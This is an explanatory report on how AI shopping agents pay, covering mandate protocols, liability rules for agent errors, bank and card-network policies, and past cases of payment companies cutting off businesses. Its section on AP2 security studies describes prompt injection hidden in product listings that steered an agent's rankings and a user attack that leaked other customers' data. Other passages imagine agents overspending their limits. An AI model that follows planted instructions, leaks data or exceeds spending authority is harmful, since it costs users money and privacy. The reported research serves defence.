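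Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google. A copy of its project page on Ecosyste.ms, *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, labels it a draft, version 0.1. The record has three layers. The card's issuer signs the first, which links the user to the card and lasts about a year. The user signs the second, which contains limits such as a maximum amount or a list of merchants. The third ties the agent's purchase to those limits. For the filter, the second layer would include the $40 maximum.

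If the agent paid $43, anyone comparing the layers would see that it had exceeded its authority. But the record can't stop the payment by itself, so a bank, network or merchant has to check it before the payment goes through, or the token has to carry the same limit.

Under Verifiable Intent, as under AP2, the merchant has a say in whether the user must return to confirm a purchase. If the user is present, the record confirms that they approved the basket. If the user is absent, the merchant can use the record to judge whether to ask for further confirmation, The Paypers reports. According to PPC Land, companies receive only the information they need to deal with fraud or a dispute. Mastercard says the format can work with other wallets, platforms and rival payment networks. Nishant Kaushik, FIDO's technology chief, treats Verifiable Intent and AP2 as parts of a common foundation for agents'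 payments.

| Choice | AP2 v0.2 | Agentic Commerce Protocol | Verifiable Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on goods | Merchants and product numbers | One merchant and one checkout | Includes a list of merchants |
| Limit on amount | Optional | Required | Available |
| User's presence | Optional, but the shop or wallet can require it | Left to the platform | Optional, but the shop can ask for confirmation |
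| Proof of the user's approval | Signature by the user or the agent's company | No signed mandate in the payment request | Signature by the user, on top of one by the issuer |
| What payment companies see | Amount, payee, card and a hash of the basket | Card details, allowance and fraud-risk signals | The minimum for fraud checks or disputes |

Who signs the credential affects who can block an agent. Verifiable Intent starts with a credential from the user's bank, so a bank that distrusts agents could refuse to issue one. AP2 lets the agent's company sign instead, so the bank may not be able to object until the payment reaches it.

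### Default caps and company spending rules

None of these designs sets a default dollar amount. Whoever supplies the agent's app or card chooses it, and that choice probably affects more people than the optional fields do, because many users never change a setting. According to an unconfirmed report, the default on the agent card from Robinhood, the US trading app, is $100 a month. A cap of that size would let the agent buy the filter but limit the damage from a runaway agent, even if the user had never opened the settings.

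Companies need more elaborate rules, and many already have them. A finance department can issue a virtual card that works only with certain suppliers or types of merchant, between set dates and up to a set amount. A large order may also need a manager's approval and a purchase order number.

AP2 can express part of this. Suppose an office replaces its filter every month. A payment mandate could allow one payment a month, up to 12 in all, with limits of $40 per payment and $480 in total. Somebody then has to keep a running total. A credential provider that sees every payment can do this, but a processor that handles only one shop's orders can't know what the agent spent elsewhere.

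AP2 fits other company rules badly. It defines the user as the human who both starts the task and provides the financial authority, but in a company an employee often starts the task and a manager provides the authority. AP2 has no standard limits for types of merchant or a second person's approval, so a company would have to define its own, and suppliers' software might reject them. A checkout mandate also can't be split between orders. If the company approves 20 filters and one supplier has only 12, the agent can't buy the other eight elsewhere under the same mandate. AP2 also doesn't specify how one agent can pass a mandate to another, although a company might well want one agent to collect requests and another to do the buying.

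For now, an ordinary virtual card with tight limits may serve a company better than a mandate. The card's issuer can enforce the limits without new software at the shop, but it usually can't see which product the agent chose.

### What the security studies of AP2 found

AP2's designers assume that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model reads. They therefore tell developers to treat every AI model in the system as a potential attacker and rely on the mandate to limit the damage. If a dishonest product page misleads the agent, the user should lose no more than $40 on one of three approved cartridges.

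This works well against manipulation that comes after the user has signed. But the agent also drafts the mandate. If it reads the dishonest page on the first day, it may put a poor cartridge on the list, and the user may sign without realizing the cartridge is poor, in which case every later check would pass.

Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, tested whether a shopping agent could be manipulated before anything was signed. They built one on version 0.1 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten runs with honest listings, it ranked the products sensibly. In ten runs with instructions hidden in one product's description, it put that product first every time. In six of those, the ranking plainly went against the user's preferences, such as the brand, yet the signatures remained valid throughout.

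In another ten runs, a malicious user tried to make the system reveal a different customer's data. The system revealed the data in two runs and made a partial attempt to do so in three others. This was a failure of access control, which signed mandates are not designed to provide.

The samples are small, so two leaks in ten runs are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%, although ten successes out of ten suggest a rate above roughly 70% for that setup. The model was an older one, and newer ones may resist better. The tests also measured rankings rather than completed purchases. In this version the user still had to approve the basket and might have noticed the wrong brand, a check that would be missing if no human were present at the purchase.

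Aviv and colleagues examined version 0.2, which allows this. They catalogued 48 threats across five ways of deploying the protocol, rated eight as high-risk in at least one of them, and showed on their test system that all eight were feasible. The count is little evidence of how often such attacks would happen, since there was no live system to observe. But they assumed that the cryptography was sound and the approval screen was free of AI, and still found that a validly signed purchase could differ from what the user wanted. The weakness was in the product data, messages and software tools that influenced the agent's choice before anyone signed.

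Aviv and colleagues cite earlier research showing that attackers could reuse version 0.1 mandates or attach them to a different transaction. Version 0.2 added defences against reuse, including the links between open and closed mandates. A protocol can fix this kind of flaw more easily than a bad choice of filter, because software can recognise a copied signature but has no comparable test for whether a filter was chosen well.

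The proposed fixes therefore focus on safeguards outside the agent. Debi and colleagues recommend screening product descriptions and other outside text before the model reads them. They also recommend that separate software, which the model can't influence, check sensitive actions such as fetching a customer's data. Aviv and colleagues built a scanner that works out how a company has deployed AP2 and runs the relevant security checks, though they have tried it only on their own system. AP2's documentation suggests having ordinary code inspect each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it, and giving users notifications and a way to manage active mandates.

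Users can protect themselves with a shorter list and an earlier expiry date, but they will be asked for approval more often. If the agent still buys a bad cartridge, the mandates and receipts can at least show what each party saw. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) warns that such records don't help with a purchase the user never approved. AP2 leaves disputes to others, so the network's rules apply to disputed card payments.

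## Who bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing

A mandate can help prove that an agent bought the wrong part, but somebody still has to pay for it. The rules on who pays also regulate behaviour, because whoever pays for mistakes will want control over the agent. A bank that has to refund bad purchases will decline more of them. A merchant that loses both the goods and the money will want proof of who sent the agent. A developer liable for the loss would test its agent more thoroughly or ask users to confirm more orders, and a liable user would set a lower spending limit or stop delegating purchases.

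Companies may also impose controls when they don't know who will bear the loss. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America is limiting agents' access to consumer deposits while it works out who is liable for payments that AI authorises.

Suppose a user asks an agent for a dishwasher pump and ends up with an $80 charge for the wrong part. There are three ways this could happen:

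- A thief steals the agent's payment credentials and orders a part.
- The user sets a limit of $60, but the agent spends $80.
- The user sets a limit of $100, and the agent stays within it but buys a pump for a different model.

In the United States, the user's rights depend on the type of card. Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from a bank account, while Regulation Z covers credit cards. Both limit what a bank can make its customer pay. The card network's rules, not these regulations, determine whether the bank can pass the loss on to the merchant.

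### A thief uses the agent's credentials

The law is clearest on theft. Under Regulation E, the user loses at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of learning that the card or credential is gone. If they wait longer and the thief keeps buying, they can lose up to $500 in total. If they still haven't reported the theft 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the thief's first purchase, no cap applies to purchases made after that. Carelessness alone doesn't raise these limits.

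Regulation Z is more generous to cardholders, capping their loss at $50. Under its official commentary, they owe nothing for an internet order that a thief placed using only the card's details.

In practice the user usually pays nothing on either kind of card, because the networks promise cardholders zero liability for unauthorised payments. The issuer refunds the $80 and can usually recover it from an online merchant through a chargeback. But if the issuer authenticated the buyer through 3-D Secure, it generally bears the loss itself, which gives merchants a financial reason to want authenticated payments, whether a person or an agent is buying.

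In the EU and the UK, the bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. It can make the user bear up to €50 of the loss in the EU or £35 in the UK, unless the user couldn't have noticed the theft beforehand. A user who was grossly negligent can lose this protection. A bank might argue that giving a password to an unknown agent was grossly negligent, but it isn't clear that a court would agree.

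The case is harder when an attacker takes control of the agent without stealing anything from it. If a malicious web page causes the genuine agent to buy a worthless part, the payment comes from software the user chose and gave access to. The bank could then argue that the user authorised the payment, as in the next case.

### The agent spends more than its limit

Regulation E treats a payment as unauthorised only if the person who made it lacked actual authority and the consumer got no benefit. An agent with a $60 limit has no actual authority to spend $80. But a payment doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it the card or other means of access. In the official commentary's example, a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority given, and the consumer is fully liable until they tell the bank to stop accepting that person's payments.

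The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the US trade body for retail banks, warns that this exception may make consumers pay for their agents' mistakes. It is unsettled whether the exception applies to software. It makes sense for a co-worker, since the bank can't know what the two people agreed, but less sense if the agent's token or mandate contains the $60 limit and a payment company could have checked it.

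Under Regulation Z, a credit card charge can also be authorized through apparent authority, which depends on what the user led others to believe. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a cardholder had lent his card to a business associate and, by his account, allowed him to spend $500. The bill came to about $5,300. An Alabama appeals court held that the $50 cap on liability for unauthorized use didn't protect him, because he had voluntarily let the other man use the card. A bank could make the same argument about an agent. The user could reply that nobody who could read the $60 limit had reason to believe the agent was allowed to spend $80.

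Visa treats an agent's purchase as the cardholder's own, which leaves little room for a fraud chargeback. The user may still have a claim against the agentic payment provider if it failed to enforce a limit on the agent's purchases. Mastercard's public rules have no equivalent, so the outcome on its network is less certain.

*Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), a briefing by the London law firm Freshfields, finds no UK guidance on who pays when an agent exceeds its spending limit. A rule in EU and UK payment law might help, because it lets a payer reclaim a card payment if the authorisation didn't specify the exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected. An $80 charge against a $60 limit seems to qualify if the user's original instruction counts as the authorisation. If the agent's later approval of the basket counts instead, the authorisation specified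 the exact amount and the rule doesn't apply.

Freshfields suggests that regulators might borrow from the UK's rules on push-payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. The sender's payment company usually has to reimburse the victim, up to £85,000, and the recipient's company covers half. Our user might still get nothing back, because payment companies may deduct an excess of up to £100 from each claim, unless the customer is vulnerable, and the pump cost less than that.

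### The agent misreads the request

An agent that buys the wrong model of a product but stays under its spending limit has followed every rule that software could check. FBT Gibbons considers a similar case, in which an agent buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price. On the firm's reading of current legal opinion, that payment might not count as unauthorised under Regulation E, because the consumer gave the agent access and defined the general task. *AI in banking*, by the banking software company Backbase, argues by analogy that the bank doesn't have to refund you if a friend borrows your card to buy a sandwich and comes back with a Tesla.

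If the user paid by credit card, Regulation Z lets them dispute a charge for goods that the merchant didn't deliver as agreed. They can also raise some complaints about a merchant with the card issuer if the purchase cost more than $50 and took place in their home state or within 100 miles of home. But this merchant delivered exactly the pump that the agent ordered, so the user would have a good case only if the listing was wrong, for example if it said the pump fitted a model that it doesn't fit. Network chargebacks for goods that don't match their description have the same limitation.

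EU and UK payment law probably treats the purchase as authorised too, but consumer law matters more here. Someone who buys goods online can generally cancel within 14 days without giving a reason, so the user can return the pump without proving that the agent misunderstood anything, though they may have to pay the return postage. US federal law gives online shoppers no general right of this kind, so the outcome depends on the shop's returns policy.

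| What happened | Regulation E (debit) | Regulation Z (credit) | Network rules | EU and UK law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief used the credentials | Bank pays all but $50 if the user reports promptly. Settled. | Issuer pays at least $30, and usually all $80. Settled. | User pays nothing; issuer or merchant pays. Settled for ordinary cards. | Bank pays all but €50 or £35. Gross negligence is open to dispute. |
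| The agent exceeded its limit | User pays if software counts like a co-worker. Disputed. | User probably pays. Disputed where others could see the limit. | User pays under Visa's rules. Mastercard's position is a matter of inference. | No UK guidance. Disputed. |
| The agent misread the request | User probably pays. Untested. | User pays unless the merchant was at fault. Fairly settled. | User pays unless the goods don't match the listing. Fairly settled. | User probably pays under payment law but can usually return the pump. |

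The US gap worries lawyers because misreading a request is an ordinary mistake. FBT Gibbons advises banks to decide now how they'll classify these disputes, since the customer's rights and the bank's duties differ among Regulation E, Regulation Z and the chargeback rules. Financial services lawyers also expect litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

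### Banks have started writing their own answer

In November 2026, the US banks Citi, PNC and Citizens updated their customer agreements to make customers responsible for what outside agents do with their accounts, according to *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026), which summarises reporting by TechCrunch. JPMorgan and Bank of America had announced similar policies the month before. Citi's terms apply even if someone hacks the agent, but customers who use Citi's own agents don't take on this extra liability.

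Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) is milder. From 24 November, the bank may treat a request made through an outside AI tool as if it came directly from the customer, and it reserves the right to block some tools.

These agreements mainly concern agents that log in to a bank account, which an agent paying a shop with a card token may never do. The terms also can't override federal law, because the statute behind Regulation E voids any agreement that waives the rights it gives consumers. If the law treats a hacker's payment as unauthorised, Citi still has to refund it. The open question is whether a customer who gives the tool access has legally authorised the payment. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reports that regulators are looking into whether banks' liability policies on agents are unfair.

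A bank's terms can change what people do even if they wouldn't survive a lawsuit. Few people will sue over $80 to challenge them, and a customer who believes they'll have to pay for a hacked agent's purchases has a reason to use the bank's own agent, or none.

### American Express will pay, if the agent is registered

In April 2026, American Express announced Amex Agent Purchase Protection, which it called an industry first, along with tools for developers of shopping agents. The company plans to protect eligible cardholders from charges that result from an agent's error. PYMNTS's *American Express to Back Purchases Made by Customers’ AI Agents* describes this as a future benefit with conditions. The cardholder must have authorised the agent, the agent must be registered with American Express, and it must have sent the company an authenticated record of what the cardholder wanted to buy.

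To meet these conditions, the developer has to accept American Express's controls. The company offers its developer kit to select developers. The Paypers lists five services in the kit: registering agents, enrolling cards, recording the purchaser's intent, issuing tokens and sharing basket details. American Express uses the record of intent to approve payments and help settle disputes. It also plans to give cardholders detailed spending controls in its app, according to This Week in Fintech.

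The protection should help most when the agent overspends, because American Express can compare the $60 limit with the $80 charge. A misread request is harder to prove. If the record names the right dishwasher and the agent bought a pump for another one, the mistake is clear. But if the agent recorded the wrong dishwasher and the user approved the record, the purchase will match it, and the user's claim would depend on whether American Express accepts that as an agent's error.

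This scheme doesn't cover cardholders who use an unregistered agent, although the ordinary rules on stolen cards still protect them. It presumably also excludes purchases where the agent types a card number into a shop's web page, since American Express then receives no record of intent. That could exclude a lot of purchases, because Forter found that most agent orders in late November went through shops' ordinary pages. The scheme also doesn't cover a user who gets the right pump and changes their mind.

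American Express can make this promise more easily than Visa because it usually acts as the card's issuer as well as the network. Visa would have to decide which of its member banks, or their merchants, should pay. The promise was also cheap when American Express made it because agents were buying little. Luke Gebb, the company's head of innovation, told Fortune (2026) that there had probably been as many press releases about agents' purchases as actual transactions. If agents start buying more, the company will have to decide whether to keep paying for errors or tighten its registration rules.

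American Express's promise to cover registered agents' mistakes also gives users a reason to choose those agents, even if an unregistered one is cheaper or better at finding pumps. A good developer that can't get registered would have to compete without that coverage.

### The bank sees the payment but may not see the instruction

Any rule that depends on what the user asked for needs evidence of the request. At the November 2026 annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large US banks, a panel discussed how banks could verify what shoppers had delegated. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper had authorised.

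For the dishwasher pump, the bank would see $80, the date and the name of the shop, whether the user had asked for that exact pump, a cheaper one or a kettle. To find out which, the bank has to ask its customer, who may misremember or lie, or the agent's developer, which may have an interest in showing that its software worked.

Giving the bank the full instruction would help, but the user would lose some privacy. The panel raised a related concern that a shopping task could give the agent access to more of a bank account than the purchase requires, so an error could cost much more than one dishwasher pump.

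A New York enforcement attorney at the conference said AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. A good argument for this is that the developer can test the agent on thousands of purchases and fix its faults for everyone, whereas a bank sees only card payments. A user can do little more than check the final basket, which defeats part of the purpose of delegating.

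The argument for making developers pay is weaker when an agent misreads a request. Some users would blame the agent for purchases they simply regretted, and a developer that had to refund them would probably ask for confirmation of every order. Large developers could absorb the refunds more easily than small ones. A fair rule might make the developer pay when its agent breaks a recorded limit, but leave purchases based on ambiguous requests to the shop's returns policy. That would also give developers a reason to turn vague requests into limits that software can check.

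### How a loss rule put chip readers in American shops

The card networks have used liability to change merchants' conduct before. Until the mid-2010s, most US cards relied on a magnetic stripe, which thieves could copy onto a blank card. A chip is much harder to copy because it creates a new code for each payment. But merchants had to buy new terminals to read chips, while the banks that issued the cards generally paid for counterfeit fraud in shops.

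On 1 October 2015, the major payment networks moved the loss from the issuer to the merchant's side when a thief used a counterfeit copy of a chip card at a terminal that couldn't read chips. The issuer still paid if it hadn't put a chip in the card. The change made old terminals more expensive to keep, although the networks didn't ban them and no US law required merchants to install chip readers.

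Merchants responded quickly to the liability rule. Visa counted 392,000 US merchant locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and about 2.7 million in December 2017. It also reported that counterfeit fraud at merchants that had upgraded fell by 76% between December 2015 and December 2017. This doesn't isolate the effect of the rule, since the merchants that upgraded may have differed from the rest and banks were issuing more chip cards at the same time. Still, chips directly block this kind of fraud, so they probably caused much of the fall.

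A rule that makes one kind of payment safer can push criminals towards another. The Federal Reserve estimated that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, the first full year after the chip rule took effect, while remote fraud, mostly online, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Total card fraud went up, although the chip rule didn't cause all of the increase in remote fraud, because online shopping was growing anyway.

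The deadline also hurt some merchants that had tried to comply. In a 2016 lawsuit, a Florida grocery business said it had bought chip readers but couldn't use them until the payment industry certified them. Meanwhile, it received chargebacks for fraud that the readers might have stopped. Petrol stations got more time because replacing the payment equipment in pumps was expensive, and their deadline eventually moved to April 2021.

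A network could treat agents the same way. It could make merchants pay for disputed agent orders unless they had checked the agent's signature, or make the issuer pay once they had. Checking signatures would remain optional, but many merchants would find it too expensive to skip. The grocer's complaint suggests that such a rule should take effect only when merchants can get the software they need.

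### Efficiency or bargaining power

People have long disagreed about whether payment networks can be trusted to choose good loss rules. One common view is that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. If the parties could bargain freely, they might agree to this rule themselves, since it would leave them more money to share.

Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued in *Private Disordering? Payment Card Fraud Liability Rules* (2010) that the most powerful party in a card network sets the fraud rules, rather than merchants, cardholders and banks negotiating them. The loss therefore often falls on whoever is least likely to leave when costs rise, even if they can do little to prevent fraud. As evidence, Levitin pointed to nearly identical payment systems that divided losses very differently. They couldn't all have chosen the most efficient division,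 but the differences made sense if they reflected bargaining strength.

The chip rule, which came five years later, fits this account only partly. It assigned the loss to whichever side had failed to adopt the safer technology, which is close to what an efficient rule would do. But the networks chose the technology and the date. Most US issuers also didn't require a PIN with the new chip, so a thief could still use a stolen card in a shop that had paid for a new terminal.

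Defenders of private rules can point to how well the networks treat cardholders. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that the major networks voluntarily go beyond federal law by giving cardholders zero liability and additional chargeback rights. If powerful companies always pushed losses onto weaker parties, the networks would presumably have left consumers to pay the first $50.

This is a good reply to the idea that private rules always hurt consumers, but it doesn't defeat Levitin's argument. Issuers and networks have a reason to be generous to a cardholder who loses $50 to a thief, because the cardholder can easily switch to another card. But most shops can't afford to refuse Visa. The association itself says that the networks fund these protections through the fees merchants pay to accept cards, so merchants help pay for a real benefit to cardholders even though they have less choice.

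The association thinks new federal legislation on agents is unlikely soon and suggests that the industry consider network rules covering developers, merchants, marketplaces and banks. It represents the banks, which would gain if developers took on some of the losses. The proposal may still be sound, since developers can often prevent an agent's mistakes at the lowest cost. But the card networks want to keep large AI companies as partners, and those companies can bargain over the rules in a way that a small shop or an individual user can't.

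## How payment companies have restricted or refused lawful businesses

A card network can change what other companies do by shifting losses, or by cutting a business off, either directly or through a bank. Nearly all past cases involve sellers that lost the ability to take card payments. AI agents are usually buyers, so these cases are only a partial guide to how payment companies might treat agents.

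### How a fine becomes a closed account

Mastercard and Visa penalise sales they consider illegal or bad for their brands, through programmes called BRAM and VIRP respectively. According to LegitScript's *Mastercard and Visa Rules*, a guide from a company that screens merchants, both programmes fine the acquirer rather than the merchant. The offences include counterfeit goods and illegal drug sales, but also activity that merely poses a "reputational risk".

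Contracts then pass the fine on to the merchant. Suppose Mastercard fines an acquirer $25,000 over a small shop that takes payments through Stripe, and the acquirer recovers the money from Stripe. Under the service terms that Stripe (2026) updated in September, the shop must repay Stripe unless Stripe's negligence or misconduct caused the fine. If the network's terms conflict with Stripe's, the network's terms apply. The shop accepts any later changes to the network's terms by continuing to use the service.

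If the shop can't pay, Stripe or the acquirer has to. A processor that earns a few hundred dollars a year from a shop has little reason to take that risk, so it will tend to drop businesses that might break a rule as well as those that do, especially if the rule is vague.

Processors also monitor merchants before any fine arrives. The processor Checkout.com lists what makes it investigate a merchant in *What changes is Mastercard making to its scam monitoring program*. One trigger is a letter from Mastercard linking the merchant to a suspected scam. Another is when the share of payments that issuers approve falls by at least half, or to below 30%, over 72 hours in which the merchant handled more than 25 purchases.

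A merchant may never learn exactly why its account was restricted. Under the US user agreement that PayPal (2026) updated in June, the company can limit an account based on "confidential criteria" that it needn't disclose. It can also hold the balance for up to 180 days, and sometimes longer. Changing processors may not help, because acquirers check MATCH, a shared Mastercard list of merchants that other acquirers have dropped. Mastercard's rulebook has a process for reviewing penalties, but those penalties are imposed on banks rather than merchants.

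### Four businesses that lost payments

In four well-known cases, the pressure came from very different places. The rules that payment companies cited were much alike.

| Business | Who pressed for it | Rule cited | What happened | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiLeaks, 2010 | US officials called its publications illegal, but no court ordered a cut-off | Bans on illegal activity | PayPal, Mastercard and Visa stopped donations | Partly, after a lawsuit in Iceland |
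| Backpage, 2015 | An Illinois sheriff | Bans on illegal activity | Visa and Mastercard stopped payments for all its adverts | No, although a court ruled against the sheriff |
| Pornhub, 2020 | A newspaper columnist and campaigners | Bans on unlawful content | Visa and Mastercard stopped payments on the site | Not for Pornhub, but Visa resumed payments for some sister sites |
| Steam and itch.io, 2025 | An Australian campaign group | Mastercard's rule on illegal or brand-damaging sales | The stores removed or hid adult games | Partly, as itch.io soon relisted free adult games |

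WikiLeaks began publishing secret US diplomatic cables on 28 November 2010. Amazon stopped hosting the site on 1 December, after Senator Joe Lieberman's staff had contacted the company. Amazon said it acted because of its terms of service, not the senator's inquiry. PayPal, Mastercard and Visa cut off donations over the following week. WikiLeaks had not been convicted of anything, and in January 2011 the US Treasury said it lacked the evidence to sanction the organisation. The payment companies had therefore cut off donations to an organisation that the Treasury would not sanction. WikiLeaks later said it had lost 95% of its revenue.

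A contract lawsuit partly reversed the cutoff of donations to WikiLeaks. DataCell, which collected the donations, sued Valitor, Visa's partner in Iceland, and in 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court upheld an order to reopen the payment service. DataCell could win because it had a contract with Valitor, but merchants generally have no contract with the network itself.

In June 2015 Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, wrote to Visa and Mastercard demanding that they stop letting people use their cards to buy adverts on Backpage, a classified-advertising site. Both companies complied. According to *Backpage.com, LLC v Thomas J. Dart, Sheriff of Cook County*, a case summary from Stanford's WILMAP, they stopped payments for every advert, including those that had nothing to do with sex. Backpage then had to give its adverts away.

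Backpage sued Sheriff Dart, but the trial judge refused a preliminary injunction (Tharp 2015, *Backpage.com, LLC v. Dart*). According to Techdirt, the judge reasoned that Dart had no legal authority over the networks. The appeals court reversed in November. Courthouse News reports that Judge Richard Posner wrote that Dart had signed the letters as sheriff and had meant to compel the card companies to act. EFF, a digital-rights group that had filed a brief in the case, explains that the court found an unconstitutional restraint on Backpage's speech. The injunction bound only the sheriff, so Visa and Mastercard remained free to refuse the site, and they did. Backpage is an awkward example of a lawful business, because federal authorities seized it in 2018 and its chief executive pleaded guilty to facilitating prostitution.

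A payment restriction on Pornhub grew into a rule for its industry. In December 2020, the *New York Times* columnist Nicholas Kristof described videos of child abuse and rape on the site. Within a week, Mastercard said its investigation had found unlawful content, and both Mastercard and Visa stopped processing payments on the site. Pornhub then removed millions of videos from unverified users.

In April 2021 Mastercard announced standards for every site that sells adult content, which took effect that October. Acquirers had to certify that the seller checked the age and identity of everyone who uploads the material or appears in it, reviewed the material before publication and resolved complaints within seven business days. No US statute required all of these measures. Because acquirers enforced the standards and few sellers could do without Mastercard's cards, Mastercard came close to being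 the effective rulemaker for adult websites.

The checks make it harder to sell a recording of abuse, but they have also burdened lawful performers. In August 2021 OnlyFans, a subscription site that many of them relied on, announced a ban on sexually explicit material and blamed its banks. It reversed the decision within a week, after the banks gave it assurances.

### Who removed the games from Steam?

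In July 2025 the campaign group Collective Shout publicly urged payment companies to stop serving stores that sold games depicting rape and incest. 404 Media's *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games* reported that Steam, Valve's PC games store, had begun requiring developers to meet its payment processors' standards. A smaller store, itch.io, hid all its adult games from search, including ones that no campaigner had complained about.

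Mastercard denied responsibility, saying it "has not evaluated any game" or required any restriction on the stores, according to TweakTown's *Mastercard's policies led to adult game censorship*. It also said that it allows all lawful purchases, GameGrin reports. Valve gave a different account in Kotaku's *Mastercard Denies Pressuring Steam To Censor 'NSFW' Games* (2025). It said Mastercard had ignored its request to talk directly but had communicated with processors and their acquirers. The processors then rejected Valve's policy of selling any legal game, citing Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7.

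According to Spilled's *Valve reveals payment processors used Mastercard rules to force Steam content restrictions*, that rule bars illegal sales and also sales that Mastercard, at its discretion, thinks may damage its reputation, so a lawful game can break it.

Most of what the two companies said can be true at once. A processor that feared a penalty could read Mastercard's rule strictly and press Valve to remove a game without Mastercard ever looking at it. Mastercard could then truthfully say that it had made no decision about the game. Valve had to negotiate with companies that could enforce the rule but had no authority to relax it.

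Large sellers can't easily avoid these restrictions. Valve said in August that PayPal's acquirer for certain currencies had stopped processing all Steam payments in those currencies, including payments for games nobody had objected to.

### Free trials that turned into subscriptions

The same chain has also protected shoppers. A common trick is to offer a free sample of a skin cream and then charge the customer's card every month until the customer notices. In 2019 Mastercard required merchants that sell physical goods through free trials to get the cardholder's approval when the trial ends, before the first charge. They must also send the cardholder the amount, the payment date, the merchant's name and instructions for cancelling.

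Visa followed in April 2020. Digital Transactions' *Stricter Visa Rules for Trial Offers and Promotions To Take Effect* reports that its rule was similar but also covered digital goods. US law already required clear disclosure, consent and a simple way to cancel, and the networks added a second approval at the end of a trial. Consumer agencies could still sue dishonest sellers.

The networks acted partly out of self-interest. Visa said these offers cost its banks millions of dollars in customer calls, write-offs and replacement cards. In this case, the networks' interest in cutting those costs matched shoppers' interest in avoiding unwanted charges. With adult games, the network protected its brand, but some customers could no longer buy a product they wanted.

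Enforcement was still blunt. One acquirer, Priority Technology Holdings, closed 1,200 merchant accounts to comply with Mastercard's rule. The closures may have stopped a lot of deceptive billing, but their number doesn't show how many of the merchants were dishonest.

### How governments use the chain and restrain it

The sheriff in the Backpage case went to the payment companies for something he couldn't get through the courts. In 2013 the US Department of Justice tried a broader version of this, called Operation Choke Point, which investigated banks and processors that took money from consumers' accounts on behalf of fraudulent merchants. Many of these payments were direct bank debits rather than card payments, but the logic was the same, because a bank that fears an investigation will drop the processor or merchant that might cause one.

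One bank, Four Oaks in North Carolina, paid $1.2 million to settle the Justice Department's claims. Critics said the pressure also reached lawful businesses. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, had published a list of higher-risk merchants that included payday lenders and ammunition sellers alongside Ponzi schemes. The agency withdrew the list in 2014, and the Justice Department declared the operation over in 2017.

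Payday lenders sued the bank regulators, and some observers thought the Backpage ruling strengthened their case. Credit Slips' *How Backpage Is Different from Choke Point* (2015) disagreed, arguing that Posner had assumed facts that weren't in the record and that the two cases differed greatly even if his ruling was right. One difference is that bank regulators have legal authority over banks, while the sheriff had none over Visa. The Supreme Court has since limited informal pressure by regulators too, holding in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that a New York regulator would violate the First Amendment by coercing insurers and banks into dropping a gun-rights group because of its advocacy.

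In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans", that aims to stop banks from denying services to customers because of their political or religious beliefs or "lawful business activities" (Mayer Brown, *President Trump Signs Debanking Executive Order*, 2025). The order tells regulators to remove reputation risk from their guidance, review past practices and, within 180 days, produce a strategy against debanking (Nelson and Moran, *Executive Order Briefing*, 2025). It also gives the Small Business Administration 60 days to notify its lenders and 120 days to identify and reinstate eligible clients (IBTimes UK, *Amid Mastercard-Visa Censorship Fiasco, Trump Hits Back at Financial Giants*, 2025).

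In October 2025 the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, proposed a rule to stop examiners from criticising banks over reputation risk. In December the OCC published preliminary findings that the nine largest national banks had restricted services to some lawful industries, including adult entertainment and firearms.

The executive order came six days after Valve's statement, but it would have helped Valve only indirectly. Covington's *Executive Order Raises Temperature on Debanking Issues* (2025) explains that the order directs the Small Business Administration and the agencies that supervise banks and credit unions. Mastercard is neither a bank nor a credit union, so its rule on brand damage stayed in place. An acquirer that drops a games store to avoid a Mastercard fine could argue that it is managing a financial risk, which the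 order allows. A regulator would have to address Mastercard's rule as well as the acquirer's conduct to prevent this.

### What Stripe's and PayPal's terms say about agents

Several of Stripe's contracts cover agents. In March, Stripe (2026) set terms for Stripe Projects, a preview service through which a developer's agent can buy software and hosting. The terms define an agent as software that can act at least semi-independently for someone in a transaction, and they cover even a chain of agents that the user can't fully see.

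Under Stripe's terms, the user is responsible for every purchase the agent makes, even if the agent exceeded its authority or hallucinated, unless Stripe's technical error caused the purchase. If a developer asks an agent to rent a small server for $20 a month and it rents a large one for $2,000, the developer owes the money and has to take the dispute to the hosting company.

Stripe doesn't promise to check the agent, and the user must make sure it is trustworthy. American Express, by contrast, plans to cover registered agents' errors. Stripe's users must also declare that they are acting as a business, not a consumer. Stripe can end their access without giving notice or a reason.

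By contrast, Stripe (2026) requires users of Stripe Console, another preview service, to verify all proposed actions themselves before execution. In September, Stripe changed its general terms so that an AI agent's actions legally bind the business using it, according to ConductAtlas' *Stripe Terms of Service*, an automated summary of the changes.

PayPal promotes shopping by agents. When PayPal (2025) launched its services for such purchases, it told merchants that they would remain the merchant of record, meaning the legal seller, for every agent order. But older clauses in its US user agreement are hard to apply to agents. One forbids using robots to monitor or copy PayPal's websites without permission. This could cover an agent that reads account pages, but it doesn't clearly cover one that only pays.

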